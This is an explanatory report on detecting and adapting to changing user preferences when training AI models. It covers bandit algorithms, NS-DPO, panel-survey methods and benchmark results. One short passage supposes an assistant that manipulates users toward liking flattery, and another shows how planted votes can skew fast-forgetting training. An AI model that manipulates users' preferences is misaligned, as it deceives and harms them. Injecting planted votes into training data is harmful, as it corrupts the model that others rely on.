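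Wei and Luo designed MASTER, an algorithm that does this without knowing how often or how much the rewards will change. It runs many copies of an ordinary algorithm, such as UCB, on a random schedule, some for a few rounds and some for very long. At any moment it follows the copy with the shortest scheduled run. Short runs can reveal large changes quickly, and long runs can reveal small ones. MASTER restarts if a run's rewards are clearly above the upper limit of its earlier estimates, which suggests that some option has improved, or if recent rewards fall clearly below the estimates, which suggests that the current choice has got worse. Wei and Luo proved that in most settings it achieves the smaller of the two best rates. For sudden changes, fixed windows, fixed discounts and restarts on a fixed timetable had achieved L^(1/3) × T^(2/3) at best, even with L known.

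MASTER needs extremely long runs before both of its tests for change can work. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the differences it tests can't exceed 1, but in shorter runs the margins it requires are larger than that. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, proved that the two tests can't both work in runs shorter than 1.24 billion steps, or 143 billion for the simplest bandit with two options. At a million conversations a day, those runs would take more than three years and nearly 400 years. In shorter runs, MASTER behaves much like an algorithm that restarts at random. For runs of up to 400 trillion steps, its guaranteed limit on regret is also larger than the number of steps, T, which is the most any algorithm could lose.

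The rates in the table above leave out constants and logarithms, which here are large enough to make an algorithm with an optimal rate useless. In simulations with sudden changes, Gerogiannis and colleagues found that algorithms with standard change detectors consistently did better than both MASTER and random restarts.

### Which changes are worth a restart

In a dueling bandit, the comparison version of the problem, the learner shows two answers and receives only the user's choice between them. One way to measure the loss from showing an answer is by how far the current favourite's win rate against it exceeds 50%. If 70% of users prefer the detailed answer to the short one, showing the short one adds a loss of 20 percentage points and showing the detailed one adds none. The learner can avoid all loss only by pairing the favourite with itself, but that comparison gives no information about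 users' preferences.

If the share then falls to 55%, the detailed answer is still the favourite and the learner still loses nothing by choosing it. CUSUM would eventually, and correctly, raise an alarm, but a learner that restarted would discard its evidence and test short answers again even though its choice was still right. If the share falls to 40%, the learner loses 10 points each time it chooses the detailed answer, so a restart is worthwhile. A good restart rule for a dueling bandit therefore responds only to changes that make the learner lose points by keeping its current choice. This is harder with more than two answers, because most users may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which leaves no overall favourite to compare with.

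Training a language model is different because the developer uses the strength of the preference as well as its direction. After the preference for an answer falls from 70% to 55%, the updated assistant should write differently, even though that answer is still the preferred one.

### Weighting comparisons by age

Son and colleagues apply discounting to language models with non-stationary direct preference optimization (NS-DPO). It extends direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

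Start with the usual training goal at the present time T: maximise the expected reward r(x, a, T) of answer a to prompt x, minus a penalty of strength β for moving away from a reference model. If π(a|x) is the probability that the trained model gives answer a, and π_ref(a|x) is the same for the reference model, the best possible model satisfies

r(x, a, T) = β log( π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x) ) + β log Z(x)

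The reward is thus a function of the language model's own probabilities. The term Z(x) depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels out. The model then gives the recorded choice, in which a user preferred a to a′, the probability σ(h), where

h = β log( π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x) ) − β log( π(a′|x) / π_ref(a′|x) )

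Ordinary DPO adjusts the language model to minimise the sum of −log σ(h) over all comparisons, whenever people made them. NS-DPO multiplies each term by γ to the power of the comparison's age:

loss = sum over all comparisons of γ^age × ( −log σ(h) )

The newest comparisons have age 0 and full weight. With γ = 1 the method is ordinary DPO.

If every time step has the same number of comparisons, the weights of the steps add up to 1 + γ + γ² + ... = 1/(1 − γ). The memory is therefore about 20 steps for γ = 0.95 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99. The weights fall gradually, so at γ = 0.95 a comparison from 20 steps ago still has 36% of its original weight. The developer chooses the length of a step, so γ = 0.95 could mean a memory of 20 days or 20 weeks.

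A larger γ, like a longer window, makes the estimate less noisy but slower to follow a change. Suppose an assistant gets ten comparisons per step and the share choosing the detailed answer drops suddenly from 70% to 55%. After k steps, the weighted average is still too high by 15 × γ^k percentage points on average. Once the old data have faded, its standard deviation is √( 0.55 × 0.45 × (1 − γ) / (10 × (1 + γ)) ).

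| γ | Memory in steps | Error from old data after 20 steps | Error from old data after 100 steps | Random error (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5 | 0.2 points | 0.0 points | 5.2 points |
| 0.90 | 10 | 1.8 points | 0.0 points | 3.6 points |
| 0.95 | 20 | 5.4 points | 0.1 points | 2.5 points |
| 0.99 | 100 | 12.3 points | 5.5 points | 1.1 points |

Faster forgetting removes the old preference sooner but leaves less data to average, so chance has more influence. No value in the table is best throughout. The overall error is smallest with 0.90 after 20 steps, with 0.95 after 100 steps, and with 0.99 if preferences then stay the same for long enough.

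Son and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the trained model falls short of the best one at time T. For a simplified type of model, the bound shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, while for standard methods with fixed preferences it shrinks with the square root. Halving the bound therefore takes sixteen times as much data, rather than four times as much. The proof assumes that the developer knows a limit on the total drift and uses it to set γ.

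The NS-DPO experiments trained Llama 2, a language model with seven billion parameters, on comparisons spread over 100 time steps. In one set, a program called PairRM chose the preferred answers up to a certain step, and another, ArmoRM, chose them after that and in the test. When the switch came late and the programs disagreed on most pairs, NS-DPO matched the test choices up to 20 percentage points more often than ordinary DPO. With a switch at step 81, four fifths of the data reflect the old choices, but setting γ to 0.95 puts almost two thirds of the weight on the new ones. The two methods did about equally well when the programs disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer, or when there was no switch.

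Another set used survey answers from different countries. The preferences shifted gradually from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. NS-DPO predicted more than 60% of the final preferences correctly, while methods that ignored time predicted about 55%. Adding the date to each prompt so that the model could learn the trend made no meaningful difference.

Son and colleagues simulated drift by switching between reward models or between groups of people, so nobody in these experiments changed their mind. They always tested against the later preferences, which made following the change the right answer by design. In a third set of experiments, where the labels switched from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety, they set γ with a formula that uses the date of the switch, which a developer would not know. The exact value may not matter much, though, since accuracy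 stayed above 80% for every γ from 0.5 to 0.97 in a small synthetic test.

### Forgetting only what has changed

Discounting treats all old data alike, although a user who now wants shorter answers probably still wants accurate ones. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) is designed to forget only the outdated part. It leaves the language models unchanged and trains a small network to choose, for each user, among several answers the models have already written. The network predicts the user's rating of each answer and tracks how uncertain its predictions are for different combinations of user and answer features.

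In an ordinary algorithm of this type, every rating reduces the uncertainty about similar cases, and between rebuilds nothing raises it again. PEARL adds a way back up. It tracks a running average of the prediction errors for each user, with 70% of the weight on the latest one. If a new error is larger than this average, PEARL increases the uncertainty along the features of the answer that caused the surprise, in proportion to the square of the error. It then picks the answer with the highest value of

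predicted rating + c × user's average error × uncertainty about this answer

where c is a constant. Suppose the network is equally sure about a user's taste for length and for formality, with a squared uncertainty of 0.01 for each. A rating of a long answer that is off by half the scale raises the first to 0.0125 at the default setting and leaves the second at 0.01. A few more surprises make the system try other lengths, while users whose ratings it predicts well go on getting the answers it expects them to like.

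The tests used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated answers from 21 language models. After initial training, the experimenters reversed some users' ratings, so that their favourite answers became their least favourite. The table gives the average rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, after ten passes through the data. "Greedy" is a version that keeps learning but always picks the answer with the highest predicted rating.

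| Users with inverted ratings | PEARL | PEARL without the added uncertainty | Greedy | No further learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.681 | not reported | 0.684 | 0.664 |
| 25%, abruptly | 0.651 | 0.649 | 0.631 | 0.604 |
| 50%, abruptly | 0.641 | 0.616 | 0.601 | 0.541 |
| 75%, abruptly | 0.667 | 0.640 | 0.621 | 0.480 |
| 75%, over three passes | 0.641 | 0.639 | 0.605 | not reported |

Picking answers at random scored about 0.54, so with three quarters of users inverted, a system that had stopped learning did worse than chance. With half of users inverted, the best sliding window scored 0.560 and the best discounted version 0.614. The window's poor result is unsurprising, since it held at most 1,000 ratings for 1,500 users.

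The evidence for selective forgetting itself is weaker. In the gradual test it added only 0.2 points on a 100-point scale, so nearly all of PEARL's lead over the greedy version came from exploring more with users whose ratings it predicted badly. The greedy version was ahead while the ratings were changing, and PEARL overtook it only after they had settled. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy didn't test preferences that keep moving, which they consider unrealistic. The ten passes reused the same recorded interactions, about three per user. After one pass, which is closer to what a real assistant would get, PEARL was clearly ahead only with 75% of users inverted, and it was behind with 25%.

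Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy point out that PEARL's error average responds to a change within a single interaction, but it responds just as fast to one careless rating. PEARL increased its uncertainty in about 40% of interactions, far too often for an increase to be a sign that someone's preferences had changed. A false alarm does little harm if the system only tries a different answer next time, but an uncertainty increase would be a poor reason to retrain a model for everyone.

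Forgetting can also be a mistake if the old preference comes back, as with users who want short answers on weekdays and long ones at weekends. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, discuss models that adapt to the history in their input without retraining, and note that old evidence can mislead after a change and become useful again when earlier conditions return. Such a system would do better to store old evidence and decide when it applies than to delete it.

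### Why these methods follow any change

Like any method whose reward depends on time, NS-DPO and the bandit algorithms follow a change in the votes whatever caused it. How far they follow a temporary change depends on how quickly old votes lose weight.

Suppose a week of deadlines lowers the share choosing detail from 70% to 55% for seven days. With one step per day, the weighted share falls by 1 point by the end of the week if γ = 0.99, by 4.5 points if γ = 0.95, and by almost 12 if γ = 0.80. A developer who chose 0.80 to keep up with users would have retrained the assistant for brevity just as they were going back to normal.

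Fast forgetting also gives planted votes more influence. If an assistant gets 1,000 honest votes a day and someone adds 273 votes for the short answer on the latest day, the weighted share falls from 70% to 69.1% with γ = 0.95, but to 61.6% with γ = 0.5. A separate line of work studies algorithms that learn under a corruption budget, an assumed limit on the amount of false data, and aims to resist such shifts rather than follow them.

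*BECON* (Bui and Huynh, 2026) studies systems that receive a stated preference, which may be out of date, and also infer one from recent interactions. The system blends the two, relying more on the inferred preference when it is more certain of it. If a user has set the system to give detailed answers but their recent history strongly suggests a preference for short ones, the answers get shorter. This helps when the user has forgotten to change the settings. But the system's certainty is only about what preference the recent history implies, so it could be just as certain when much of that history comes from someone else's clicks.

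Dynamic regret can be misleading when the system itself changes users' preferences. In Wei and Luo's set-up, the environment fixes all the reward functions before the learner makes its first choice, so the learner can respond to changes but can't cause them. An assistant, however, can change what its users prefer. If it gradually accustoms them to flattery and then supplies it, it may be giving the highest-rated answer at every moment, and a developer who computed regret from those ratings would find very little. The calculation leaves out the ratings users would have given without the assistant's influence.

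## Telling lasting change from noise in one person's answers

A fall in the share of users who prefer detailed answers doesn't show who changed their mind, because different people may have voted each time. A developer can learn more by asking the same people the same question again, as sociologists have done for decades in what they call panel studies. But people often give a different answer the second time even though their view hasn't changed.

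### Why two answers are not enough and three can be

Smith and Stephenson's *An Analysis of Test/Retest Experiments* lists many ways a person's answer can change when their opinion hasn't. People misread the question, forget something, or hide an unpopular opinion. Someone who thinks the ideal family has "five or six" children may, if the interviewer insists on one number, say five this year and six the next.

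A developer might ask users to rate from 1 to 7 how much they like detailed answers, then ask again six months later. The usual summary is the test-retest correlation, which is 1 if the two sets of ratings line up perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. A correlation of 0.60 could mean that the ratings are noisy and nobody's preference has changed, or that the ratings are perfectly accurate and many preferences have changed. The correlation measures error and true change together, which Smith and Stephenson call the fundamental problem of asking twice.

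A third round of answers helps separate real change from noise. Noise lowers the correlation between any two rounds by the same factor, however far apart they are. But real change accumulates, so it lowers the correlation between the first and third rounds more than the correlation between neighbouring rounds.

The sociologist David Heise turned this into a method in 1969. Long (2025), in *Reevaluating the Stability of Media Use*, defines reliability as the proportion of the variation in people's answers that comes from real differences between them. Stability is the correlation the answers would have without any noise. In Heise's model, each observed correlation is the reliability multiplied by the stability over the same interval. With s for stability and the numbers marking the rounds,

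r₁₂ = reliability × s₁₂

r₂₃ = reliability × s₂₃

r₁₃ = reliability × s₁₂ × s₂₃

Two rounds give only the first equation, which has two unknowns. Three rounds give three equations with three unknowns, and the solution is

reliability = r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃

stability from first to third round = r₁₃² / (r₁₂ × r₂₃)

If neighbouring rounds correlate at 0.60 and the first and third at 0.54, the reliability is 0.36/0.54 = 0.67 and the stability is 0.2916/0.36 = 0.81. Much of the large shift in people's preferences over the year that the raw correlation of 0.54 suggests is therefore noise. With neighbouring rounds held at 0.60, the table shows how the split between noise and real change depends on the correlation between the first and third rounds.

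| Correlation of first and third rounds | Reliability | Stability, first to third round | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 | All noise |
| 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.81 | Mostly noise, some change |
| 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.36 | All change |

The solution depends on several assumptions. The answers must be equally reliable in every round. Errors in different rounds must be unrelated, which fails if people remember their earlier answer and repeat it. The first round's preference must affect the third only through the second, which fails for someone who tries short answers for a few months and then falls back on an old habit.

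Long argues that researchers often break the last assumption, and that the formula then underestimates reliability and overestimates stability. If the true reliability in the example were 0.90, the stability from the first to the third round would be 0.54/0.90 = 0.60, not 0.81. The error arises because the formula treats real but temporary variation as noise. This does limited harm if the developer only wants to know about lasting change, but it would mislead anyone studying how moods affect feedback.

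Long suggests checking the assumption by testing whether the first answer still helps to predict the third once the second is known. But the first answer can help even when the assumption holds, because the second answer is noisy and the first adds information about the same preference. In the worked example, where the assumption holds exactly, the first answer still gets a weight of 0.28 in the prediction, against 0.43 for the second. Only more rounds can separate this effect of noise from a failure of the assumption.

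The estimates also require data from many people. According to *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability*, which examines Heise's type of model, the estimates can vary widely from sample to sample, and small violations of the assumptions can bias them a lot.

With 300 people, chance can easily shift a correlation by 0.04. If the correlation between the first and third rounds were 0.50 instead of 0.54, the stability would drop from 0.81 to 0.69, and at 0.58 it would rise to 0.93.

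Even a perfect estimate of stability misses a change that is the same for everyone, because correlations depend on how people compare with one another. If every user's liking for detailed answers dropped by one point, the stability would still be 1, so a developer has to track the average as well.

Hout and Hastings (2012), in *Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items*, applied Heise's method to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults that questioned the same people in 2006, 2008 and 2010. The median reliability was 0.92 for factual questions but 0.66 for attitude questions, so about a third of the variation in answers to a typical attitude question was noise. Rating a chatbot's reply is probably more like answering an attitude question than a factual one.

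For a question about confidence in the executive branch of the federal government, the formula gave a reliability of 10.0, when the maximum is 1. This is probably because the presidency changed hands between the second and third rounds, so people were judging a different administration. Users are also judging something different when a developer asks how much they like an assistant's answers before and after an update. To measure a change in the users, the developer should save a pair of answers and show that same pair each time.

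### Lasting updates and returns to a settled view

Heise's formulas describe a group. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, look at what people do after changing an answer: do they keep the new one or go back? They compare two models. In the active updating model, each answer y starts from the previous one, so the effect of any new influence v carries forward:

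yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + vₜ

In the settled dispositions model, each answer starts from the person's fixed tendency U, and the effect of a new influence is gone by the next round:

yₜ = U + vₜ

If people update, the second answer is the best guide to the third and the first adds nothing. If they have settled views, the first and second answers are equally good guides. Kiley and Vaisey test this by fitting

expected third answer = α + φβ × second answer + (1 − φ)β × first answer

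Here α is a constant, β measures how well the two earlier answers together predict the third, and φ is the second answer's share of the weight. A φ of 0.5 fits settled views, and a φ near 1 fits lasting updates. For the three rows of the table above, φ would be 0.50, 0.61 and 1.00.

One of the survey's questions was whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second rounds. If all 257 had settled views, about half would repeat the new answer in the third round, because the answer that didn't match their view is as likely to be the first as the second. 147 people repeated it, 18 more than half, so Kiley and Vaisey see evidence of lasting change in less than 1% of the sample. The real number would still be small but could be about twice as high, since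 37 lasting changers plus half of the other 220 people also make 147.

Kiley and Vaisey found no sign of lasting updating in about 40% of 183 questions, and only weak evidence of it in most of the others. In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) tried a second method that uses all three answers instead of only predicting the third. Across 536 sets of answers, a model of settled views fitted better in 71% and a model of updating fitted better in 16%. The rest were inconclusive. Vaisey and Kiley recommend assuming that a changed survey answer is not permanent unless there is evidence that it is.

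Changes were more likely to last when something external supported them, such as joining a church or buying a gun. Views on gay rights also changed permanently while the issue was prominent in politics. On a few questions, only people under about 30 showed any lasting change.

Some researchers doubt that lasting change is so rare. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) notes that the evidence for stability comes from short panels, while longer ones increasingly show changes after major life transitions. A four-year panel captures few of these transitions. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* attributes the disagreement to researchers asking whether people change rather than how much.

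The test is more useful to an AI developer than the percentages, because most adults have had years to form a view on abortion, while someone who started using an assistant last month may have no settled view on how long its answers should be. The test misses any shift that moves everyone equally, because the constant α absorbs it. It also can't distinguish new lasting changes in every round from noise around a settled view.

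A developer with a longer series of answers from one person can use a changepoint method, which divides the series into periods with a constant level so as to minimize the sum of the misfit and a penalty for each change of level. Ordinary versions measure misfit by squared distance, so outliers have a lot of influence. For example, suppose twelve weekly ratings are all 6 except for a single 1 in the middle, and the penalty is 10 per change. Fitting one level to the whole series gives a total of about 23, while treating the low week as a separate period gives 20 for the two changes, so the method reports that the person's taste changed and changed back.

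Robust versions cap how much any one observation can add to the total that the method minimizes. With a cap of 4, the bad week adds 4 and the method ignores it. If the series ended with three ratings of 1, ignoring them would add 12 and a single change only 10, so the method would report a change. The cap and the penalty determine how long a departure must last before the method reports it. But a month of low spirits could still be mistaken for a new preference, and few users rate anything often enough to provide such a series.

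### Changing choices about who gets a kidney

Keswani and colleagues studied the problem with the kind of data AI developers use. They asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient had eight features, including the number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add, past drinking and past violent crimes. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 passed every attention check and completed at least three of the five sessions, which were spread over up to two weeks.

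Each session had 60 comparisons. The same six appeared twice in every session, with the features in a new order and the patients on random sides so that people wouldn't recognise them. In the easiest two of the six, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the hardest, the features split four to four.

For each repeated comparison, Keswani and colleagues calculated response stability, or how often a person gave their own most common answer. On average, people changed their answers 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They changed more often when they found the choice hard, took longer over it, or used more of the features. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the changes are not just random noise. But pure noise would also produce the most reversals on hard choices, because in the Bradley-Terry formula, someone who rates two patients almost equally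 picks each about half the time, even if their values never change.

A second measure, model stability, tracks changes in how someone decides. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each session's 60 answers to estimate how much weight the person gave each feature. They then used the models from two sessions to predict the person's choices in 10,000 random comparisons and measured how far the models' agreement exceeded chance. If two models agree 80% of the time when chance would give 50%, the score is 0.30/0.50 = 0.60. Agreement was slightly lower between sessions further apart (correlation −0.12). Some of the disagreement must come from having only 60 answers per session, since careless choices in a sample that small can noticeably change the fitted weights.

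Splitting the participants at the median on both measures gave four groups.

| Group | People | Pattern across sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Stable answers, stable model | 147 | Relied increasingly on the features that mattered most to them |
| Stable answers, unstable model | 49 | Did the same, but started out using more features |
| Unstable answers, stable model | 55 | Kept using many features in much the same way |
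| Unstable answers, unstable model | 153 | Kept using many features but changed the weights |

The researchers then trained AI models to predict each person's choices. A Bradley-Terry model trained separately on each person made 16 more wrong predictions per hundred in the least stable group than in the most stable one. For a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers together, the gap was only 5 per hundred, but it made more errors than the Bradley-Terry model in every group.

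In the least stable group, prediction errors also increased with the time since training in three of four tests. This increase is better evidence of real change than the high error rate, because steady noise would make a prediction for tomorrow as bad as one for next week. It doesn't show that the change lasted beyond the two-week study.

Keswani and colleagues also explain why choices alone don't reveal the reason for a change. People in the first two groups came to rely on fewer features over the sessions. They may have been mentally tired and taken a shortcut, in which case an AI system should learn from their earlier, more careful choices. Or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case it should learn from the later ones. Both explanations fit the same recorded choices, so giving recent data more weight would be right only if people's judgment had settled.

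The unstable groups' answers are just as ambiguous. These people may not have formed their preferences yet, or they may think that when a decision affects someone's life, each case should be considered afresh. Keswani and colleagues regard this ambiguity as a basic limit of learning from people's choices and recommend collecting their reasons too.

### Preferences before and after a life event

Knowing what happened in someone's life might help explain a change. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) followed 160 people through seven surveys over 13 weeks. In each survey, participants rated 52 everyday preferences, from food to risk, on a seven-point scale. They also named something new they expected to do before the next survey and rated six preferences it might affect. Two weeks later, they reported whether they had done it and rated the same six again.

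Li and colleagues counted an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least a set number of points. For the 470 events with complete ratings that had happened or were under way, the result depends heavily on how many points a rating had to move.

| Minimum movement | Share of events that count |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% |
| 2 points | 45.7% |
| 3 points | 17.5% |
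| 4 points | 6.6% |

A one-point difference on a seven-point scale could easily be noise, so Li and colleagues use a threshold of three points. Their 17.5% estimate may still include noise. It leaves out events that people delayed or cancelled, so there is no comparison with people whose plans fell through. If each rating independently had a 13% chance of moving three points by accident, about 18% of events would count even if no event had any effect. Real noise may well be lower, but we can't rule out that level from this estimate.

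The estimate also compares only two surveys, so it has the same problem as any test-retest correlation. The released data could support a better analysis because they include the delayed and cancelled events. In later surveys, participants also kept rating the preferences linked to earlier events, which would show whether the changes lasted. A comparison with cancelled events could still be misleading, because whatever made someone cancel a trip, such as an illness, could also change their preferences. And 87% of participants worked in data annotation or AI training, so they may not answer surveys as other people do.

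### Whether AI models notice a changed preference

Li and colleagues used these results to build a test for AI models. They generated six months of conversations for each of 360 simulated users. Each life event had a 15% chance of changing a user's preferences, and the user then mentioned the event without stating the new preference. One user, a restaurant owner, at first likes comforting stories when she is upset, but after several events she prefers step-by-step plans. When she asks for a confidence boost before a debate, the model must choose among five replies, including a story and a three-step plan.

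Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest of the 25 models on the 4,245 questions, with 52.8%. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. That is possible because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had all got wrong without seeing the conversations. With a looser filter, the average score was about 12 points higher.

Wrong answers from all 25 models matched the outdated preference more often than chance would predict. With four wrong replies to choose from, chance would give 25%, but the average was 29.2% and the highest 37.8%. The effect is small, though. Average accuracy was only 2.7 points lower for changed preferences than for unchanged ones, so most of the errors have some other cause.

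Li and colleagues tested two newer models on a subset of 200 questions about changed preferences. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 63.5%. Neither did better when all the irrelevant conversations were removed, so the length of the history was not the main obstacle. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the new preference raised their scores by 22 and 11 points, respectively, compared with the shortened history.

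In a check of 60 questions, three annotators read the old preference and the conversation about the event, and the majority chose the intended new preference 86.7% of the time. But unlike real users, the simulated users change preferences only when the generator changes them, so the test can't show whether a model would mistake a bad day for a new preference. In the human data, large shifts followed only about one event in six, so an assistant that inferred a new preference from every promotion or breakup would usually be wrong. The large gain from one added sentence suggests that the assistant should ask the user instead of guessing.

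### How to check whether a change will last

While collecting ordinary feedback, a developer can roughly measure noise by showing users the same saved pair of answers twice in one session, as in the kidney study. This works because few people change their preferences within an hour. If 15% of users contradict themselves within a session and 24% do so over three months, carelessness doesn't explain the extra nine points. People who remember their first choice may repeat it, which makes the noise look smaller than it is. Mixing the pair in with others and swapping the positions of the answers reduces this risk.

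The extra nine points could still come from a busy season, so the developer has to wait and ask users a third time. Suppose 250 users switched from the detailed answer to the short one. If most have switched back after the busy season, retraining for brevity would have been a mistake. If most still choose the short one, the change has lasted at least that long. The wait should outlast any temporary influence the developer suspects, though a longer wait also leaves more time for new changes.

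Varying a question's wording shows whether the answer depends on it. Someone who wants "thorough" answers but not "long" ones may have no firm view on length. The developer should assign wordings at random in every round, because if everyone got a new wording at once, its effect would be impossible to tell from a change over time. Averaging several questions on the same subject also reduces noise. If one question has a reliability of 0.67, a standard formula gives 0.86 for the average of three equally reliable questions with independent errors. Kiley and Vaisey found that combining questions this way made answers more consistent without affecting the estimate of lasting change.

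Asking users for their reasons can distinguish cases that look identical in their votes. One user may choose a short answer because of a deadline, and another because they now know the subject. People's accounts of themselves aren't always accurate, and Keswani and colleagues found differences between the priorities people reported and those their choices implied. But a reason often implies a prediction that the developer can check. A user who has learned the background to one subject should still want detailed answers about others, while a user in a hurry should want short answers about everything. A reason may also reveal that the user learned the background from the assistant, which repeating the question wouldn't show.

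All of these checks depend on people coming back. In the kidney study, 1,227 people passed the attention checks, but two thirds of them completed fewer than three sessions. Vaisey and Kiley warn that if the people who leave a panel are more likely to change their minds, the answers of those who stay will make lasting change look rarer than it is.

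## Changes in who answers and how they use the scale

Few users judge the same pair of answers twice, so a developer usually has to compare judgments from different groups of users. The average can then change because the groups differ, even if nobody's preferences have changed. It can also change because people have started to use the words or numbers on the form differently.

### When the mix of respondents changes

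Suppose students choose the detailed answer 80% of the time and professionals choose it 40% of the time. During term, students cast 75% of the votes, so the detailed answer gets 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 40 = 70% of all votes. In the holidays, students cast only 37.5% of the votes, and the detailed answer's share is 0.375 × 80 + 0.625 × 40 = 55%. Its share falls by 15 percentage points even though no student or professional has changed their preferences.

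The sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for analysing such differences in the 1950s, as the economist Eva Sierminska recounts. It splits the change in the average into two parts:

within-group part = sum over groups of new share × (new rate − old rate)

mix part = sum over groups of (new share − old share) × old rate

Here the within-group part is zero and the mix part is −30 + 15 = −15 points. Vaupel and Canudas Romo's *Decomposing demographic change into direct vs. compositional components* gives a version for averages that change continuously, in which a growing group moves the average only if its rate differs from everyone else's.

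When tastes and the mix of voters both change, how much of the shift is attributed to each depends partly on convention. Suppose the students' share of votes falls from 75% to 50% and their preference for detail falls from 80% to 70%. The average again drops from 70% to 55%. Under the formulas above, taste accounts for 5 points of the drop and the mix for 10. An equally valid version uses the old shares to calculate the taste part and the new rates to calculate the mix part, which gives 7.5 points to each. Dividing the change among many characteristics is riskier still, and *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) warns that common methods can attribute it to the wrong source.

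The developer can correct for the mix by reweighting the new votes to match the old shares. In the holiday example, each student's vote gets a weight of 2 and each professional's a weight of 0.4, which brings the average back to 70%. The reweighted average is noisier, since 1,000 votes weighted this way are only as informative as about 625 unweighted ones.

All this requires the developer to know which group each voter belongs to. If the form records language but not occupation, the students' departure looks like a change of taste within each language. The opposite error occurs when people move between groups. If a student graduates and comes to prefer short answers, their preference has changed, but the formula counts this as a change in the mix of voters. The developer can avoid this by fixing each user's group at sign-up. Stable user identifiers are better still because they let the developer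 restrict the comparison to people who voted in both periods, though those who return may not be typical.

Recorded behaviour can also change because of a fault in the data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that predicts which customers of a music service will cancel. Low activity in the data could mean that users had lost interest, or that a fault had filled in zeros for active users. When behaviour had really changed, reweighting older data estimated the model's performance score (on a scale from 0 to 1) to within 0.01. When a fault had caused the low readings, the same method was off by 0.16, compared with 0.09 for assuming that nothing had changed.

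### Finding the group in which a reward model fails

A developer may not know in advance which groups matter. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIFT, a method that searches for them. It starts with a Kitagawa-style split of the change in a model's average error into a covariate shift (a change in the inputs) and an outcome shift (a change in how outcomes depend on the inputs).

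Whether a developer sees a covariate shift or an outcome shift depends on which inputs the data include. Suppose a reward model always predicts that the detailed answer will win, and its error rises because the students have left. The rise is a covariate shift if occupation is among the inputs. Otherwise it is an outcome shift, just as it would be if people had changed their minds.

SHIFT then works in two stages:

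1. It tests whether either shift has raised the error by more than a set tolerance in any subgroup above a minimum size. It uses part of the data to find a candidate subgroup and the rest to test it, so that a chance pattern doesn't count as evidence for itself.
2. If it finds such a subgroup, it tests whether a shift in just a few variables could explain the damage. It keeps every explanation that the data do not reject.

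Because of that last rule, a small dataset can leave many explanations standing, and a person still has to check them.

In simulations where a shift harmed only one subgroup, SHIFT detected the outcome shift in 56% of runs and the covariate shift in 94%. Maximum mean discrepancy, the kernel test for comparing two windows, detected them in 6% and 46%. Singh and colleagues also trained a model on Nebraska data to predict who has public health insurance, then applied it in Louisiana. Its accuracy was 13.7% lower there, and 19.4% lower in a subgroup with about half the Louisiana data. Updating the model only for that subgroup, using the demographic variables identified by SHIFT, gave slightly better predictions overall than retraining it for everyone, though the confidence intervals overlapped.

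In another test, a model that predicts hospital readmissions did worse at a second hospital. SHIFT's leading explanation for both kinds of shift was the number of emergency visits, which the two hospitals extracted from their records differently. After the researchers corrected this discrepancy, the covariate shift no longer caused a significant drop in performance in any subgroup.

These tests compared different places rather than different time periods, and none used preference data. SHIFT could help narrow down why an assistant's preference data changed, but it couldn't establish the cause by itself. For example, coordinated accounts would appear as a covariate shift if they shared a recorded trait, such as a recent sign-up date, but could be mistaken for an outcome shift if they didn't.

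### The same score with a new meaning

An outcome shift doesn't have to mean that people like the answers less. In 1976, Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager, who studied efforts to change organisations, distinguished three kinds of change in survey scores. Bedeian, Armenakis and Gibson (1980), in *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change*, explain them:

- **Alpha change** is a real change, measured on an unchanged scale.
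- **Beta change** is a recalibration of the scale. A person gives identical behaviour a 2 the first time and a 3 the second.
- **Gamma change** is a redefinition of the concept, so that the person is no longer rating the same thing.

Suppose a user's rating of an assistant's helpfulness drops from 4 to 3. The assistant may have become less helpful to them (alpha). They may have used a better assistant and now reserve a 4 for answers of that quality (beta). Or they may have used "helpful" to mean thorough before and now use it to mean quick to read (gamma).

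Researchers measuring the effect of a training course usually treat gamma change as a nuisance, because it means the scores from before and after the course can't be compared. For an AI developer it may be the most important finding, since a user who has redefined "helpful" wants different answers. A pure beta change lowers the scores but doesn't change their order, so it matters much less to a developer who trains on comparisons.

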